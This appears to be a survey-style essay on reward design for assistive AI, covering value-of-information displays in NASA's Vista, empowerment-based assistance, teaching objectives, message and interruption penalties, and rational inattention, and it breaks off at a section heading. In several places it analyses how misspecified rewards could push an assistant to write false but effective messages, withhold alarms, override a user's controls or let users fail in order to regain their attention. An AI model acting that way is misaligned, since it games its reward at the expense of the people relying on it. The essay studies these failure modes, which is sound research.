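The usual value of information is an average over what a test might show, and for a perfect reasoner it is never negative if the test is free. EVRI can be negative because the assistant has already seen the result. Suppose a pressure reading would raise the operator's estimate of the chance of a stuck valve from 20 to 43 percent, which is enough to prompt a shutdown. The assistant knows that the pressure sensor has failed, so on all the evidence the chance is still 20 percent. Showing the reading alone would replace an expected loss of 20 with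 a certain loss of 30, so its EVRI is −10. Such cases matter in practice, and Horvitz and Barry included the ways sensors fail in Vista's model of the engines.

An assistant that uses EVRI can also miss useful items if it checks them one at a time. Suppose it has only two relevant readings, each 1.5 times as likely if the valve is stuck. Either one alone raises the operator's estimate from 20 to 27 percent, so the operator keeps the pump running and the EVRI is zero. Together they raise it to 36 percent, and the operator shuts the pump down, which reduces the expected loss from 36 to 30. An assistant that looks only one item ahead would show neither reading. Belief matching does better here because each reading closes part of the gap. Horvitz and Barry note that finding the best display generally requires a search over all combinations of data. They suggest looking only a step or two ahead,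 or choosing among clusters of related readings that engineers have grouped in advance.

More data also takes longer to read. The *net* expected value of revealed information (NEVRI) accounts for this by making utility depend on the delay, so u(A, H) becomes u(A, H, t), where t is the time needed to review the display. The valve message then has a value of 65. Adding the unit number has a value of −5, because the operator spends another minute reading before the shutdown, so an assistant that maximizes NEVRI would leave it out. The harm from a delay depends on the situation, and a minute's delay does none if the valve is working.

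EVRI and NEVRI both assume that the user reasons as well as the assistant's own model. The *expected value of displayed information* (EVDI) drops this assumption and uses a model of what the user would actually do:

$$\mathrm{EVDI}=\sum_i p(A_i\mid E,e)\,\bar u\big(A_i,t(E+e)\big)-\sum_i p(A_i\mid E)\,\bar u\big(A_i,t(E)\big)$$

Here ū is an action's average utility given all the evidence. Suppose a new operator has a 10 percent chance of shutting the pump down before the valve message and a 60 percent chance after it. If reading takes no time, the message reduces the expected loss from 93 to 58. It is therefore worth 35 to this operator, half its value to an ideal reasoner.

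EVDI depends only on what the user does, not on why they do it. If a new operator mistook "unit 5 is active" for an alarm and shut the pump down, the message would score 70, the same as a correctly understood report about the valve. The operator would have learned the wrong meaning for the message, and might shut down a healthy pump the next time it appeared. In Vista, e is always a set of real observations, so the program can't invent an alarm. But if a designer used the same score to train an assistant that writes its own messages, the score would reward any wording that led to the right action, even if it was false.

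### What Mission Control used, and what it cost

Vista-II, which NASA put into service in 1993, used a simpler rule to decide how much to show. It monitored live telemetry, listed possible faults by probability and ranked actions by expected utility. Barry, Horvitz and colleagues explain in *Vista Goes Online*, written while the system was being certified, that the program replaced its summary of the diagnosis with a detailed display when the probability of any fault passed a threshold the user could adjust. The rule applied even if the extra detail wouldn't change what the engineer did.

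By 1995, a prototype of the next version, Vista-III, used EVRI to highlight important readings in colour. EVDI was still a proposal, though Horvitz and Barry had started on the user models it would need. They asked experts who trained flight engineers to start from the full engine model and remove the distinctions that trainees didn't know about. They also explored ways to predict a trainee's actions from the trainee's beliefs.

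An early prototype shows how much the utilities can matter even without these measures. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*, Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues describe a screen that listed the same faults twice, first ranked by probability and then by probability multiplied by the loss from delay. The second list would place a fault with a 10 percent chance and a loss of 50 above one with a 60 percent chance and a loss of 2. Ranking by probability alone would direct an engineer to the less urgent fault.

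These utilities took work to get. Barry and colleagues surveyed all the flight controllers who monitored these burns, and the numbers partly reflected the controllers' "gut feeling" about the right response to each fault. The program needed a different set of numbers for each context, such as whether the burn was critical, and it relied on the user to select the context from a menu. Mission Control could manage this because engineers knew the possible faults and valid responses in advance and Vista-II had only four actions to compare, but an assistant that helps with whatever a user asks for has no such list of problems and responses.

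The value of a message also depends on who reads it. A technician about to service the active backup unit needs its number and may not need the news about the valve. An assistant that applied the operator's utilities to the technician would withhold the only useful message. Belief matching is more wasteful, but it would tell both of them everything. Horvitz and Barry reduced the risk of withholding useful information by letting users open any information in the system by hand. That helps users who know what they are missing, but the pump operator does not know.

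Vista also shows that the assistant's current belief can be the wrong target. Some faults produce a clear pattern at first and then start to resemble a different fault. Users of Vista-II could freeze the diagnosis once a fault's probability passed a chosen level, to keep the better early diagnosis on the screen. A reward for matching the assistant's current belief would have moved the user towards the later, mistaken diagnosis.

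It is hard to say how much any of this improved decisions. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, and Barry and colleagues found that the program's parameters worked very well in tests. Comparing engineers' decisions with and without the display would have provided much stronger evidence.

### Helping without knowing the goal

If the utilities are too hard to get, the assistant could try to leave the user able to reach many different outcomes, whatever their goal is. *Empowerment* measures this ability. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use the standard definition:

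$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(\vec A\mid s)} I(\vec A;S_T\mid s)$$

The *mutual information* I is the number of bits that a person's sequence of actions, A, provides about the state after T steps, S_T. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose those actions. If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone who can reach eight places has 3 bits, and someone who can reach only one has none. Du and colleagues add empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to the assistant's ordinary reward.

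One experiment compared empowerment with goal inference in a simulated grid where a person starts in the centre with a heavy block on each side, and the assistant can move the blocks. When the assistant considered only two possible goals and one of them was right, goal inference succeeded in all 100 trials and took an average of 2.57 steps. The success rate fell to 55 percent when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50 percent when the assistant considered every square a possible goal. In the failures, the assistant put a block on the true goal and the person waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue. An empowerment-based assistant succeeded every time but took an average of 4.8 steps.

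Du and colleagues also tested the idea with 20 people playing lunar lander, the thruster game from the tilt experiment. This time, the assistant could override the player's controls instead of changing the display. Calculating empowerment exactly was too slow, so the researchers estimated it roughly by simulating ten random continuations from each state and measuring how widely the lander's final positions varied. Each person played 50 episodes with this assistant and 50 with one trained without the bonus, in counterbalanced order. The bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 17 to 33 percent (p < 0.0001), mostly because the assistant kept the craft slow and steady. Players also rated their control higher, but the difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of questions asked.

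When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant tended to override the player and hover. The objective rewards keeping options open, and a craft in the air has more places it can go than one on the ground. The player wanted to land, which meant giving up those options. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the same problem, using the example of a family deciding whether to have a child. A child limits where the family can go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having one for that reason.

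Myers and colleagues replaced the maximum with *effective empowerment*, which measures the influence a person has when they behave as they normally do. Their assistant learns to predict future states both with and without knowing the person's current action, and its reward is high when knowing the action makes the prediction much better. They also proved that high effective empowerment guarantees the person a certain average reward if the assistant plans far enough ahead, the person can reach every state and the possible goals are spread evenly over the states. The last condition poorly describes a control room, because some states, such as a wrecked pump, are almost never goals.

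They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a program trained by imitation playing the human's part. In the Cramped Room layout it scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 for an assistant that acted at random, 39.2 for one that inferred its partner's reward and 5.1 for Du and colleagues' method. It also came first in the other two layouts. This is good evidence that the new method copes better with complicated scenes, but it doesn't show whether people would like the help. In one example, the assistant followed its partner in filling an empty pot while another pot was nearly full. This increased the partner's influence, but finishing the nearly full pot might have produced a meal sooner.

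Empowerment is a poor fit for the knowledge gap at the pump. The operator can run the pump or shut it down, and the results differ whether or not they know about the valve. Looking one step ahead, empowerment is 1 bit both before and after the valve message, so the assistant gets no reward for sending it. Effective empowerment is worse, because it is 0 bits both for an operator who always runs the pump and for a well-informed operator who always shuts it down. It is 1 bit for an operator who tosses a coin, so the assistant would get the most reward for a message that left the operator undecided. Looking further ahead would help, since a wrecked pump leaves fewer options later, but the assistant would still be rewarded for the operator's options rather than their knowledge. Myers and colleagues assume that the human and the assistant see the same state, and they leave for later work tests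 in which the human's state is only partly observable.

Increasing one person's options can also reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving the rest of the team with fewer choices. They trained assistants in simulated grids that contained a user and a bystander, and compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the condition, the bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the generated grids. The rate varied a lot with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Grids with movable boxes are designed to create bottlenecks, so the percentages are weak evidence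 of how often this would happen in an office. They do show that an assistant that doesn't guess its user's goal can still favor the user at a bystander's expense.

### Teaching as the target

An assistant that makes every decision easier may leave the user no better at making decisions alone. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) compared assistants trained with a reward for good decisions to assistants trained with a reward for learning. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. One such person, Daniel, wants to become more flexible and lose weight, so pilates suits him better than skipping rope. A simulated AI advised the participants and was wrong in about a quarter of cases.

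For each question, the assistant chose one of four forms of help:

- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation on request

Its choice depended on five facts. One was which of four concepts the question tested, such as safety or the person's goal. The other four each had two values: whether the AI was right, how well the participant had done on that concept so far, how much they knew at the start, and their *need for cognition*, a personality trait that reflects how willing someone is to do mental work they don't have to do. This makes 4 × 2⁴ = 64 possible states. The reward was

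$$r=(1-\lambda)p+\lambda d$$

where p is 1 for a correct answer to the current question and d is 1 for a correct answer to a later test question without help. Setting λ to 0 rewards only accuracy, and setting it to 1 rewards only learning.

Buçinca and colleagues used *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from recorded sessions instead of experimenting on new users. They recorded 142 people who received the four forms of help more or less at random. From this data, the accuracy policy learned to show a recommendation or an explanation when the AI was right and mostly to show nothing when the AI was wrong. For people with a low need for cognition, the policy also offered the button when the AI was wrong. These people pressed it only 21 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the others, so offering it was almost the same as offering no help. The learning policy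 for this group relied more on explanations without recommendations, which make people work out the answer themselves.

Two experiments then tested the policies on new participants, 316 in one and 964 in the other. In both, people using the accuracy policy made more accurate decisions than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation, whatever their need for cognition. In the larger experiment, they also did better than people who got explanations alone or help chosen at random. Some groups did better than the AI on its own. In the smaller experiment, people with a high need for cognition got 75 percent right with the accuracy policy, compared with 59 percent without help and 71.4 percent for the AI alone.

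But the accuracy policy had access to whether the AI's recommendation was correct, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. A real assistant can only estimate its own reliability, and if the estimate is poor, it will sometimes stay silent when it is right and give advice when it is wrong. The gain in accuracy would probably be smaller in practice.

The learning policy did much worse on its own target. In the smaller experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more with it than with the accuracy policy (p = .02), but no more than people who always saw a recommendation with an explanation (p = .80). People with a high need for cognition learned about the same amount with every policy. In the larger experiment, the learning policy had no significant advantage over any alternative for either group. Buçinca and colleagues suggest they made learning harder by cutting the practice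 questions from 21 to 15 to make room for a longer test. The explanations also gave facts about single exercises but didn't cover how to weigh them against each other, which the task required.

People with a low need for cognition learned more from a policy that always gave an explanation without a recommendation than from one that gave both, but they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong (p = .04 for both). If this holds up, help that teaches people more can also lead to worse decisions while they learn, so a designer has to choose how to balance learning against good decisions. The evidence is weak because both results only just reached significance in a study with many comparisons.

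Users' ratings of how much they have learned could be misleading, though they are easier to collect than test scores. In the larger experiment, people with a high need for cognition felt they had learned more with the accuracy policy than with the learning policy, although their test scores didn't differ significantly. An assistant rewarded for these ratings could end up making people feel they have learned more without teaching them more.

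The test came at the end of the same session, which took a typical participant in the larger experiment about 14 minutes. Even a clear win for the learning policy would have shown only what people remembered for a few minutes. To reward lasting skill at the pump, the designer would have to test operators without the assistant weeks or months later, and then work out which of hundreds of messages had taught them something. Buçinca and colleagues made that second step manageable by using only one form of help for each concept within a block of training questions, so they could credit a later correct answer to that help. An operator who gets a mixture of facts, advice and lessons during every shift makes it harder to tell which help worked.

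## Putting the user's time and effort into the reward

A belief-matching reward does not penalize the assistant for taking up the operator's time, so the assistant keeps sending facts, hints or lessons as long as it expects another message to bring the operator's beliefs even slightly closer to the system's actual state.

Repetition is the simplest example. Suppose the pump operator doesn't fully trust the assistant, and treats each report of a stuck valve as 20 times as likely when the valve is stuck as when it isn't. The first report raises the operator's estimate from 20 to 83 percent, which is more than enough for a shutdown. If the operator counts a repeat as fresh evidence, the second report raises the estimate to 99 percent and closes another 0.25 bits of the gap, and the third closes about 0.01. Neither repeat changes what the operator does. But the assistant isn't penalized for repeating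 itself, and because the operator never becomes completely certain, each repeat earns it a little more reward.

A reward for good decisions has a milder form of the problem. Repeated messages are worth exactly zero, so the assistant has no reason to send or withhold them. If it has learned these values from data, a small error can lead it to send another.

### One price for every message

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each message would only partly solve the problem. A penalty of 0.3 bits would stop the repeats at the pump, but not the report that unit 5 is active, which closes 3 bits and helps nobody. Stopping that report would take a penalty of at least 3 bits, which would also stop the valve message, since that closes only 2.32 bits.

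| Price per message | What the assistant sends |
|---|---|
| Below 2.32 bits | The unit number, then the valve message |
| Between 2.32 and 3 bits | The unit number only |
| Above 3 bits | Nothing |

A uniform penalty on messages can't make the assistant send only the valve message. The penalty sets how far down the ranking the assistant goes but doesn't change the ranking, and the unit number ranks above the valve. Penalties in the middle range are the worst, because the assistant then sends only the useless unit number. Converting bits into dollars doesn't help either, since it multiplies both scores by the same number.

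Penalizing each minute of the user's time could separate the two messages by luck. If the unit message took two minutes to read and the valve message took one, any penalty between 1.5 and 2.32 bits per minute would lead the assistant to send only the valve message. But useless messages aren't reliably longer than useful ones, and a unit number is about as short as a message gets.

The same penalty works well once the benefit depends on the decision. The valve message saves 70 and the unit number saves nothing, so any penalty between zero and 70 gives the right result. A designer who overestimates the value of the operator's minute a hundredfold would probably still be within that range. Vista penalized review time this way. The systems below also measure benefit by the task, such as whether the user finished it, found the right menu item or answered correctly. They differ mainly in what they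 penalize.

### A fixed cost per prompt

The simplest penalty term is a constant. The COACH system watches a person with dementia wash their hands and gives a spoken or video prompt when they get stuck. Grześ, Hoey and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems*, built a tool that lets designers who know little about POMDPs specify such assistants by filling in a database. The resulting model tracks the state of the task, what the person is doing and which abilities they currently have, such as recognising that the tap is off. Each prompt targets one ability. In the handwashing model, a prompt about the tap raises the person's chance of regaining that ability from 50 to 95 percent.

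The reward in their case study comes to

$$R=15\cdot[\text{task finished}]+3\cdot[\text{hands clean}]-c(\text{prompt})$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. Prompts to recognise something cost 1, because Grześ and colleagues consider them more invasive, and prompts about what to do with an object cost 0.5. The costs have little to do with reading time. They are there because the person's independence matters, so a step that someone completes alone is worth more than the same step after a prompt.

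With these numbers, the simulated assistant gave one prompt too many, telling the person to finish when it had calculated a 93 percent probability that they already had. The long-run value of that prompt was 350.456, compared with 350.349 for doing nothing. When the designer raised the penalty for the prompt from 0.5 to 0.55, the assistant no longer gave it. The increase was only about half the difference between the two values, so the rest of the change must have come from the assistant's later behaviour, which a new penalty also alters, or from approximation in the solver. Either way, the designer could not have calculated the right penalty from the two values alone and had to find it by rerunning the simulation.

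This kind of tuning works if the designer can see the mistake and knows what the assistant should have done. It is less reassuring as a general method, because a penalty that fixes one situation also applies wherever else the same prompt might help. In a live trial, with the designer playing an older adult with dementia, the system announced the end of the task a second time after he had left the basin. Grześ and colleagues suggest a slightly higher penalty for that prompt too. They tested the handwashing model only in simulation and with the designer playing the client, so it isn't known whether the penalties suit real clients.

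### Predicting how long the user will take

A constant treats every prompt of one type alike, however long the person needs to deal with it. For menus, researchers can do better, because they have detailed models of how people search a list. Todi, Bailly and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, used these models to decide when a program should rearrange its menu. The reward for a new arrangement is the predicted saving in time, weighted by how often the user picks each item:

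$$r=\sum_i w_i\big(T_{\text{old}}(i)-T_{\text{new}}(i)\big)$$

Here w is the item's share of the user's recent clicks and T is the predicted time to select it. The effort of getting used to a change is part of T. Someone who has often and recently picked an item in a certain place reads that entry faster, in δ/(1 + B) seconds, where B measures how well they remember it and δ is the time for an unfamiliar entry. If they read down the list to position e, where they expect the item, and it has moved further down to position a, the predicted time becomes

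$$T_{\text{serial}}(i_e)+T_c+(a-e)\,\delta+T_{\text{pointing}}$$

When an item has moved down the list, users search as far as its old position, lose time T_c to surprise, and then read the remaining entries slowly. With invented values of 0.2 seconds for a familiar entry, 0.4 for an unfamiliar one and 1 second for the surprise, moving an item from position 3 to position 6 raises the search time from 0.6 to 2.8 seconds, excluding pointing. The move would have to save a lot of time on other items to be justified, and the program can always make no change.

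Some people search for an item from top to bottom, some jump to the group where it ought to be, and others go straight to where they remember it. Todi and colleagues calculated a reward for each strategy and offered three ways to combine them: take the average, assume the user has the best strategy, or use the lowest reward so that no type of user ends up worse off. Using the lowest reward seems sensible for a control room, where an operator who knows the panel by heart has the most to lose from a new layout.

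In simulation, the method found a menu arrangement with a shorter predicted time in 92.7 percent of trials, or 89.6 percent when a neural network replaced the slower simulations. These figures show that the search works, but they are weak evidence that it helps users, because success was measured with the same models that supplied the reward. Better evidence comes from a lab study in which the method outperformed both a fixed menu and one that rearranged itself by frequency of use.

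Langerak, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *MARLUI*, went further and trained a simulated user along with the assistant. The simulated user learns to operate an interface, and the assistant learns to rearrange it without knowing the user's goal. Both receive the same reward:

$$R=\alpha E-(1-\alpha)(T_D+T_M)+\mathbb 1_{\text{success}}$$

E is zero when the user has reached the goal and more negative the further away they are. T_D is the time to search and decide, and T_M is the time to move the hand. The last term adds 1 for completing the task. The weight α sets how much accuracy counts relative to time.

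In a test of the assistant, 12 people dressed a virtual-reality character. The character had five attributes, such as shoes and glasses, with three options each. A toolbar showed three items at a time, and a "Next" button brought up others. In the fixed version of the toolbar, each page held the options for one attribute. The assistant instead filled the three slots with the items it predicted the person would need.

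People needed 4.23 clicks on average with the assistant and 6.19 with the fixed toolbar (p < .001). But they took 12.76 seconds with the assistant and 12.6 without it, because each click took about 3 seconds instead of 2. Langerak and colleagues suggest that people had learned the order of the fixed toolbar, whereas the assistant's toolbar kept changing. Their simulated user has no memory for where items are, so the reward included no penalty for moving them. Todi and colleagues' surprise penalty is meant to provide one, although nobody has shown that adding it would have made the toolbar faster to use.

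The result also shows how much the choice of measure matters, because the assistant reduced users' clicks by almost a third but saved them no time.

### Advice that uses up attention

Some costs of a message show up only later. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, give the example of a driver who pulls into their own garage and hears a string of collision warnings. The driver stops listening, and then misses the warning that matters. In their model, the reward counts only the user's correct decisions and contains no price for advice. The cost comes from a variable θ, the probability that the user pays attention to the assistant and follows it. It changes after each decision:

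$$\theta\leftarrow\begin{cases}\theta(1-\eta) & \text{after advice the user didn't need}\\[2pt] \theta+(1-\theta)\eta & \text{after advice prevents a mistake, or the user makes one}\end{cases}$$

If the user gets no advice and decides correctly, θ stays the same. The number η controls how quickly attention changes. With η at 0.3, the value Steyvers and Mayer used, a fully attentive user who receives five unnecessary pieces of advice in a row follows the sixth only 17 percent of the time. One mistake then raises that to 42 percent.

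The simulated user was always right in familiar situations and right 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar ones, and the advice was always correct. In a run of 100 decisions, the user got 91 percent right with an assistant that planned ahead, 85 percent with constant advice and 77 percent with none. The planning assistant gave no advice in familiar situations, which saved the user's attention for unfamiliar ones. Over a wider set of simulations, its advantage over constant advice was 3 points (86.6 versus 83.6 percent). The advantage grew to 6 points when attention recovered more slowly. It disappeared when the user was right only 80 percent of the time in familiar situations, because the best policy was then to advise every time.

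A fixed penalty treats every needless alarm the same, although the tenth of the day does more damage than the first. This approach accounts for that difference. At the pump, every report about a backup unit would make the valve message less likely to be noticed, so the penalty for useless reports would reflect a harm the owner cares about.

But the model charges for effort only if it leads to inattention. A conscientious operator who reads every message, however pointless, and goes home exhausted would cost the assistant nothing. The model also has an awkward feature, in that a mistake made without advice restores attention. An assistant could in principle let the user fail in order to win them back. The planned policy doesn't appear to do this under the standard settings, since it advised about half the time, which matches the share of unfamiliar situations. Steyvers and Mayer haven't yet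 tested the attention rule on people, so its numbers are assumptions. (Users who choose in advance what to skip need a different model, which the next section takes up.)

### The cost of interrupting now

A message can also be worth sending but badly timed. At Microsoft Research, Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues (2003) built the Notification Platform, which decided whether, when and on which device to alert someone about an email, a call or a news item. It calculated a net value in dollars for each possible alert. In simplified form, the calculation is

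$$\text{net value}=\rho\,(f\,V_{\text{now}}-V_{\text{later}})-\sum_a p(a)\,C(a)$$

V_now is the value of seeing the message at once, and V_later is its value if the user sees it only when they would have checked anyway. The alert reaches the user with probability ρ, and f is the share of the message's value that remains when the user reads it on the device that receives the alert, since a phone may show only part of the message. C(a) is the cost of an interruption when the user is in attention state a, such as deep concentration or a conversation in the office. The program can't measure that state directly, so it estimates the probability p(a) of each state from the calendar, the microphone, keyboard and application use, and a camera that tracks the user's head.

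Suppose the pump operator will next look at the screen in ten minutes. Each minute of delay adds 5 to the loss from a shutdown, so alerting the operator about the valve immediately is worth 50 more than leaving the message on the screen. Sending the unit number immediately adds no value, so it never justifies an interruption. If the operator is on the phone and the penalty for interrupting the call is 1, the assistant should wait only if it expects the call to end within 12 seconds. Horvitz and colleagues describe a general version of this, *bounded deferral*, in which a device commits to delivering a message before a deadline and looks for a good moment until then.

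The formula accounts separately for how urgent the news is and how busy the user is, whereas a single penalty per message combines them. It also needs far more information. Someone has to set a penalty for each kind of alert in each attention state, and the system has to infer those states from indirect signs.

### How each measure of effort can go wrong

An assistant that learns from a measure of effort can reduce the number without making anyone's work easier. Clicks are easy to count precisely, but one crowded page needs fewer clicks than three clear ones. A pump's control panel could improve its score further by removing the page with the valve readings, and the operator would then click less but never see a fault. In MARLUI, the toolbar gained nothing by hiding what the user needed, because the simulated user then failed to finish the task and both lost reward. But the pump's assistant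 would get no signal that the operator had missed something until after the damage had occurred.

Penalising time has a similar flaw. A screen that shows one option takes less time than one that compares three, and an operator who never hears about the valve saves the minute it takes to read the message. Thinking also takes time, so an assistant that minimises time is rewarded for discouraging careful thought. This hardly matters in a menu, where users already know which item they are looking for.

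Clicks and time don't have a fixed meaning. Gaspar-Figueiredo, Fernández-Diego and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study on Reward Models for UI Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, list the number of user actions and the time to complete a task among their measures of engagement, which they want an online shop or course catalogue to increase. Langerak and colleagues treat the number of clicks as a measure of inefficiency. A confusing shop that makes customers click back and forth could therefore score well on engagement and badly on efficiency.

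Designers can measure workload with a questionnaire such as the widely used NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. These ratings can reveal strain that clicks miss, but people can't rate the effect of a message they never received. An operator whose assistant suppressed the valve alarm would truthfully report an easy shift. Answering the questions also takes time, so an assistant can't ask them after every message.

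Measuring pupil size and heart rate doesn't require the user to do anything, and users can't easily adjust either to please the assistant. Both respond to mental effort, but pupil size also changes with light, and heart rate with exercise or bad news. An assistant that learned to keep an operator's heart rate low might do so by withholding alarms. A reward that uses any of these measures also needs to count what happened at the pump, including what went wrong because the assistant kept quiet.

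### Predictive models or human feedback

An assistant could learn which interfaces people prefer instead of predicting effort. In a 2023 paper, Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues planned an experiment to test this. They would compare an interface trained on predictive models alone, one trained on the same models plus human feedback, and one that doesn't adapt. They deliberately made no prediction about which would do best, partly because a poor adaptation can surprise people and force them to relearn the layout.

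Gaspar-Figueiredo, Fernández-Diego and colleagues (2025) report in *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces* that an earlier experiment with these three conditions found no significant differences from the interface that didn't adapt. The feedback in that experiment came from the experimenter, whose taste may not have matched anyone else's. For the 2025 study, they trained a separate assistant for each of 33 master's students. Each student first compared pairs of four-second clips of an interface changing its layout, font size, colours and amount of text. A neural network learned the student's preferences from these comparisons and adjusted the reward from a predictive model based on the behaviour of 25 other people.

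The students then used an adaptive and a fixed interface to plan a trip or choose courses. They rated their satisfaction 6.90 out of 10 with the adaptive interface and 5.93 with the fixed one (p < .001). Engagement rose from 3.18 to 3.41 out of 5 (p = .016). The gain in satisfaction is fairly large, but the students could probably tell which interface was adapting to their own choices, and this may have raised their ratings. The study also had no group whose interface adapted without personal feedback, so it can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of adaptation in general, and the question in the 2023 plan is still open.

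Giving feedback also takes effort, which the reward left out. The students gave 8,356 comparisons, or about 253 each. Watching both clips for every comparison would take each student 34 minutes, before the assistant had helped with anything. That might be worthwhile for software that someone uses every day, but it would be hard to justify for a single trip.

### How much effort should count

Every method that adds a separate effort term needs a weight for it, and the behaviour of a learning program can depend heavily on that weight. Selder, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Model Breathe?*, trained 60 versions of a simulated user, an arm with 26 muscles that has to press whichever of four buttons matches the colour on a display. Their reward had three parts:

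$$r=w_{\text{bonus}}f_{\text{bonus}}-w_{\text{distance}}f_{\text{distance}}-w_{\text{effort}}f_{\text{effort}}$$

The bonus is for pressing the right button, the distance is from the fingertip to that button, and the effort is physical, such as muscle activity or jerky movement. With too much weight on effort, the arm pressed only the nearest buttons or didn't move at all. As the researchers lowered the weight, the arm reached more buttons and eventually all four, but failed attempts became more common again when they lowered the weight further. The balance within the effort term also mattered, and in one version a heavier penalty on acceleration led the arm to rest its hand near the middle of the four buttons and successfully press only one.

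The most instructive failure for belief matching occurred without the bonus, when the arm learned to touch buttons from the side. This kept the fingertip close to the target, which the distance term rewarded, but didn't press the button. Changing the effort term didn't fix it. An assistant that closes 3 bits of the gap but leaves the pump running fails in much the same way, and changing the penalty per message doesn't fix its reward.

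Selder and colleagues found that the arm often did well with no effort term, and they advise designers to add one only if the movements become unstable. That advice probably doesn't apply to messages. A wasted arm movement usually delays the bonus, so the rest of the reward already discourages it, but an unnecessary message at a quiet moment delays nothing. They studied one task and one model of the arm, and they call their sensitivity findings preliminary. Still, finding a weight by trial and error is slow, since they report that testing one reward function on such a model typically takes 12 to 72 hours.

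Researchers disagree about who should set the weight. Grześ and colleagues leave it to the designer, who can run simulations to see the effect of each penalty. They also point out that the penalties may differ between clients, since some people dislike certain questions. Using the same penalties for everyone will therefore be wrong for some clients.

Horvitz and colleagues gave users sliders to change the default penalties for interruption, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set the penalty for having to answer questions. Users know best how much an interruption bothers them, but they don't know what they would miss, and someone else may bear the consequences. For example, an operator has to deal with the interruptions but the owner pays if a pump is damaged, so an operator who sets the penalty alone has a reason to set it too high.

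How serious this is depends on what the slider controls. If it sets a price in money that the assistant weighs against a message's value to the decision, even an irritated operator who prices each interruption at 1 (a thousand dollars) will still get the valve message, which is worth 70. If it sets a minimum number of bits, an operator who turns it up to remove the unit numbers will lose the valve message first.

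The weight could also come from data. Horvitz and colleagues were working on ways to learn the burden of disruption, while Steyvers and Mayer object to explicit penalties altogether and prefer to let the burden follow from a model of attention. Their approach still involves a choice, because η partly replaces the penalty and someone has to estimate it. Rare faults make that difficult. An operator who has dismissed 200 reports about backup units has provided plenty of evidence about annoyance but none about the value of reporting a stuck valve. A program that generalises from those dismissals to all messages will also become less likely to report stuck valves, which the operator needs to know about.

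For the pump, it seems best for the owner to set the losses and the operator to set the penalty for interruptions, with learning used to suggest starting values. This assumes the user can judge and express how burdensome an interruption is, which a person with dementia at a washbasin often can't. Grześ and colleagues hope that caregivers and relatives will eventually specify such systems themselves. The person who sets the penalty for a prompt would then also be the one who avoids a trip to the bathroom when a prompt works.

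## When the user decides what to ignore

Users don't have to read everything an assistant sends. The operator at the pump can skim a report or stop after its first line, and no penalty in the assistant's reward prevents that. An assistant trained on the assumption that people read every word will misjudge the effect of its messages.

Economists study this with *rational inattention*, Christopher Sims's assumption that a person chooses how much information to process by weighing its benefit against the effort it takes. Unlike the driver who stops listening after too many needless warnings, a rationally inattentive user decides in advance which details are worth the effort, and would skip the rest even if every message so far had been useful.

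In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) found that a well-meaning sender can sometimes improve such a user's decisions by withholding information, even though the user can already ignore whatever doesn't help. This happens because the sender and the user disagree about how much effort a good decision is worth.

### A sender who doesn't count the effort

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022), in *Optimal Attention Management*, worked out the sender's best policy in a version of the model with simple formulas. The state is a number θ, the user chooses a number a, and the loss is the squared error (a − θ)². The user starts with belief μ and moves to belief ν after taking in as much of the message as they choose. Their expected total loss is

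$$\mathbb E\,(a-\theta)^2+\kappa\,\mathbb E\,\lVert\nu-\mu\rVert^2$$

Here ‖ν − μ‖ is the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities, and κ (kappa) is the weight on the effort of paying attention. The user minimises both terms together, while the sender cares only about the first. Lipnowski and colleagues give the example of a teacher who wants good exam results and doesn't count the student's effort. An assistant is in the same position if its reward counts the user's good decisions but not the user's effort.

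The sender first commits to a policy, which sets the probability of each message in each state. The user knows this policy and decides how closely to read. A user who reads less closely can't tell some messages apart. The user then acts on the resulting belief, and the best action is the average state under it.

Suppose two messages would leave a careful reader with beliefs ν and ν′ and lead to actions a and a′. Telling them apart is worth the effort if

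$$|a'-a|\ \ge\ \sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert\nu'-\nu\rVert$$

The left side is how much the difference between the messages matters for the decision, and the right side reflects the effort needed to notice that difference. Lipnowski and colleagues proved that, if no message is redundant and the messages are ordered by the actions they lead to, the user needs to apply this test only to neighbouring pairs. If every neighbouring pair passes, the user gives the messages full attention.

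With only two states, withholding information never helps. Suppose the pump's flow is either right (0) or too high (1). An exact report changes the action by 1 and the belief by √2, so the operator reads it if κ is at most 0.5. If the assistant reports some of the high cases as right, the two beliefs and the two actions move closer together in the same proportion. The operator therefore reads the reports under the same condition as before, but they contain less information.

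In 2020, Lipnowski and colleagues proved the general result that full disclosure is best for every decision problem and every attention cost of this kind if and only if there are two states. Two states amount to a single issue, so the user can choose only how much to learn. With three or more, the user also chooses what to learn about, and the sender may prefer a different choice.

### Low, right or high

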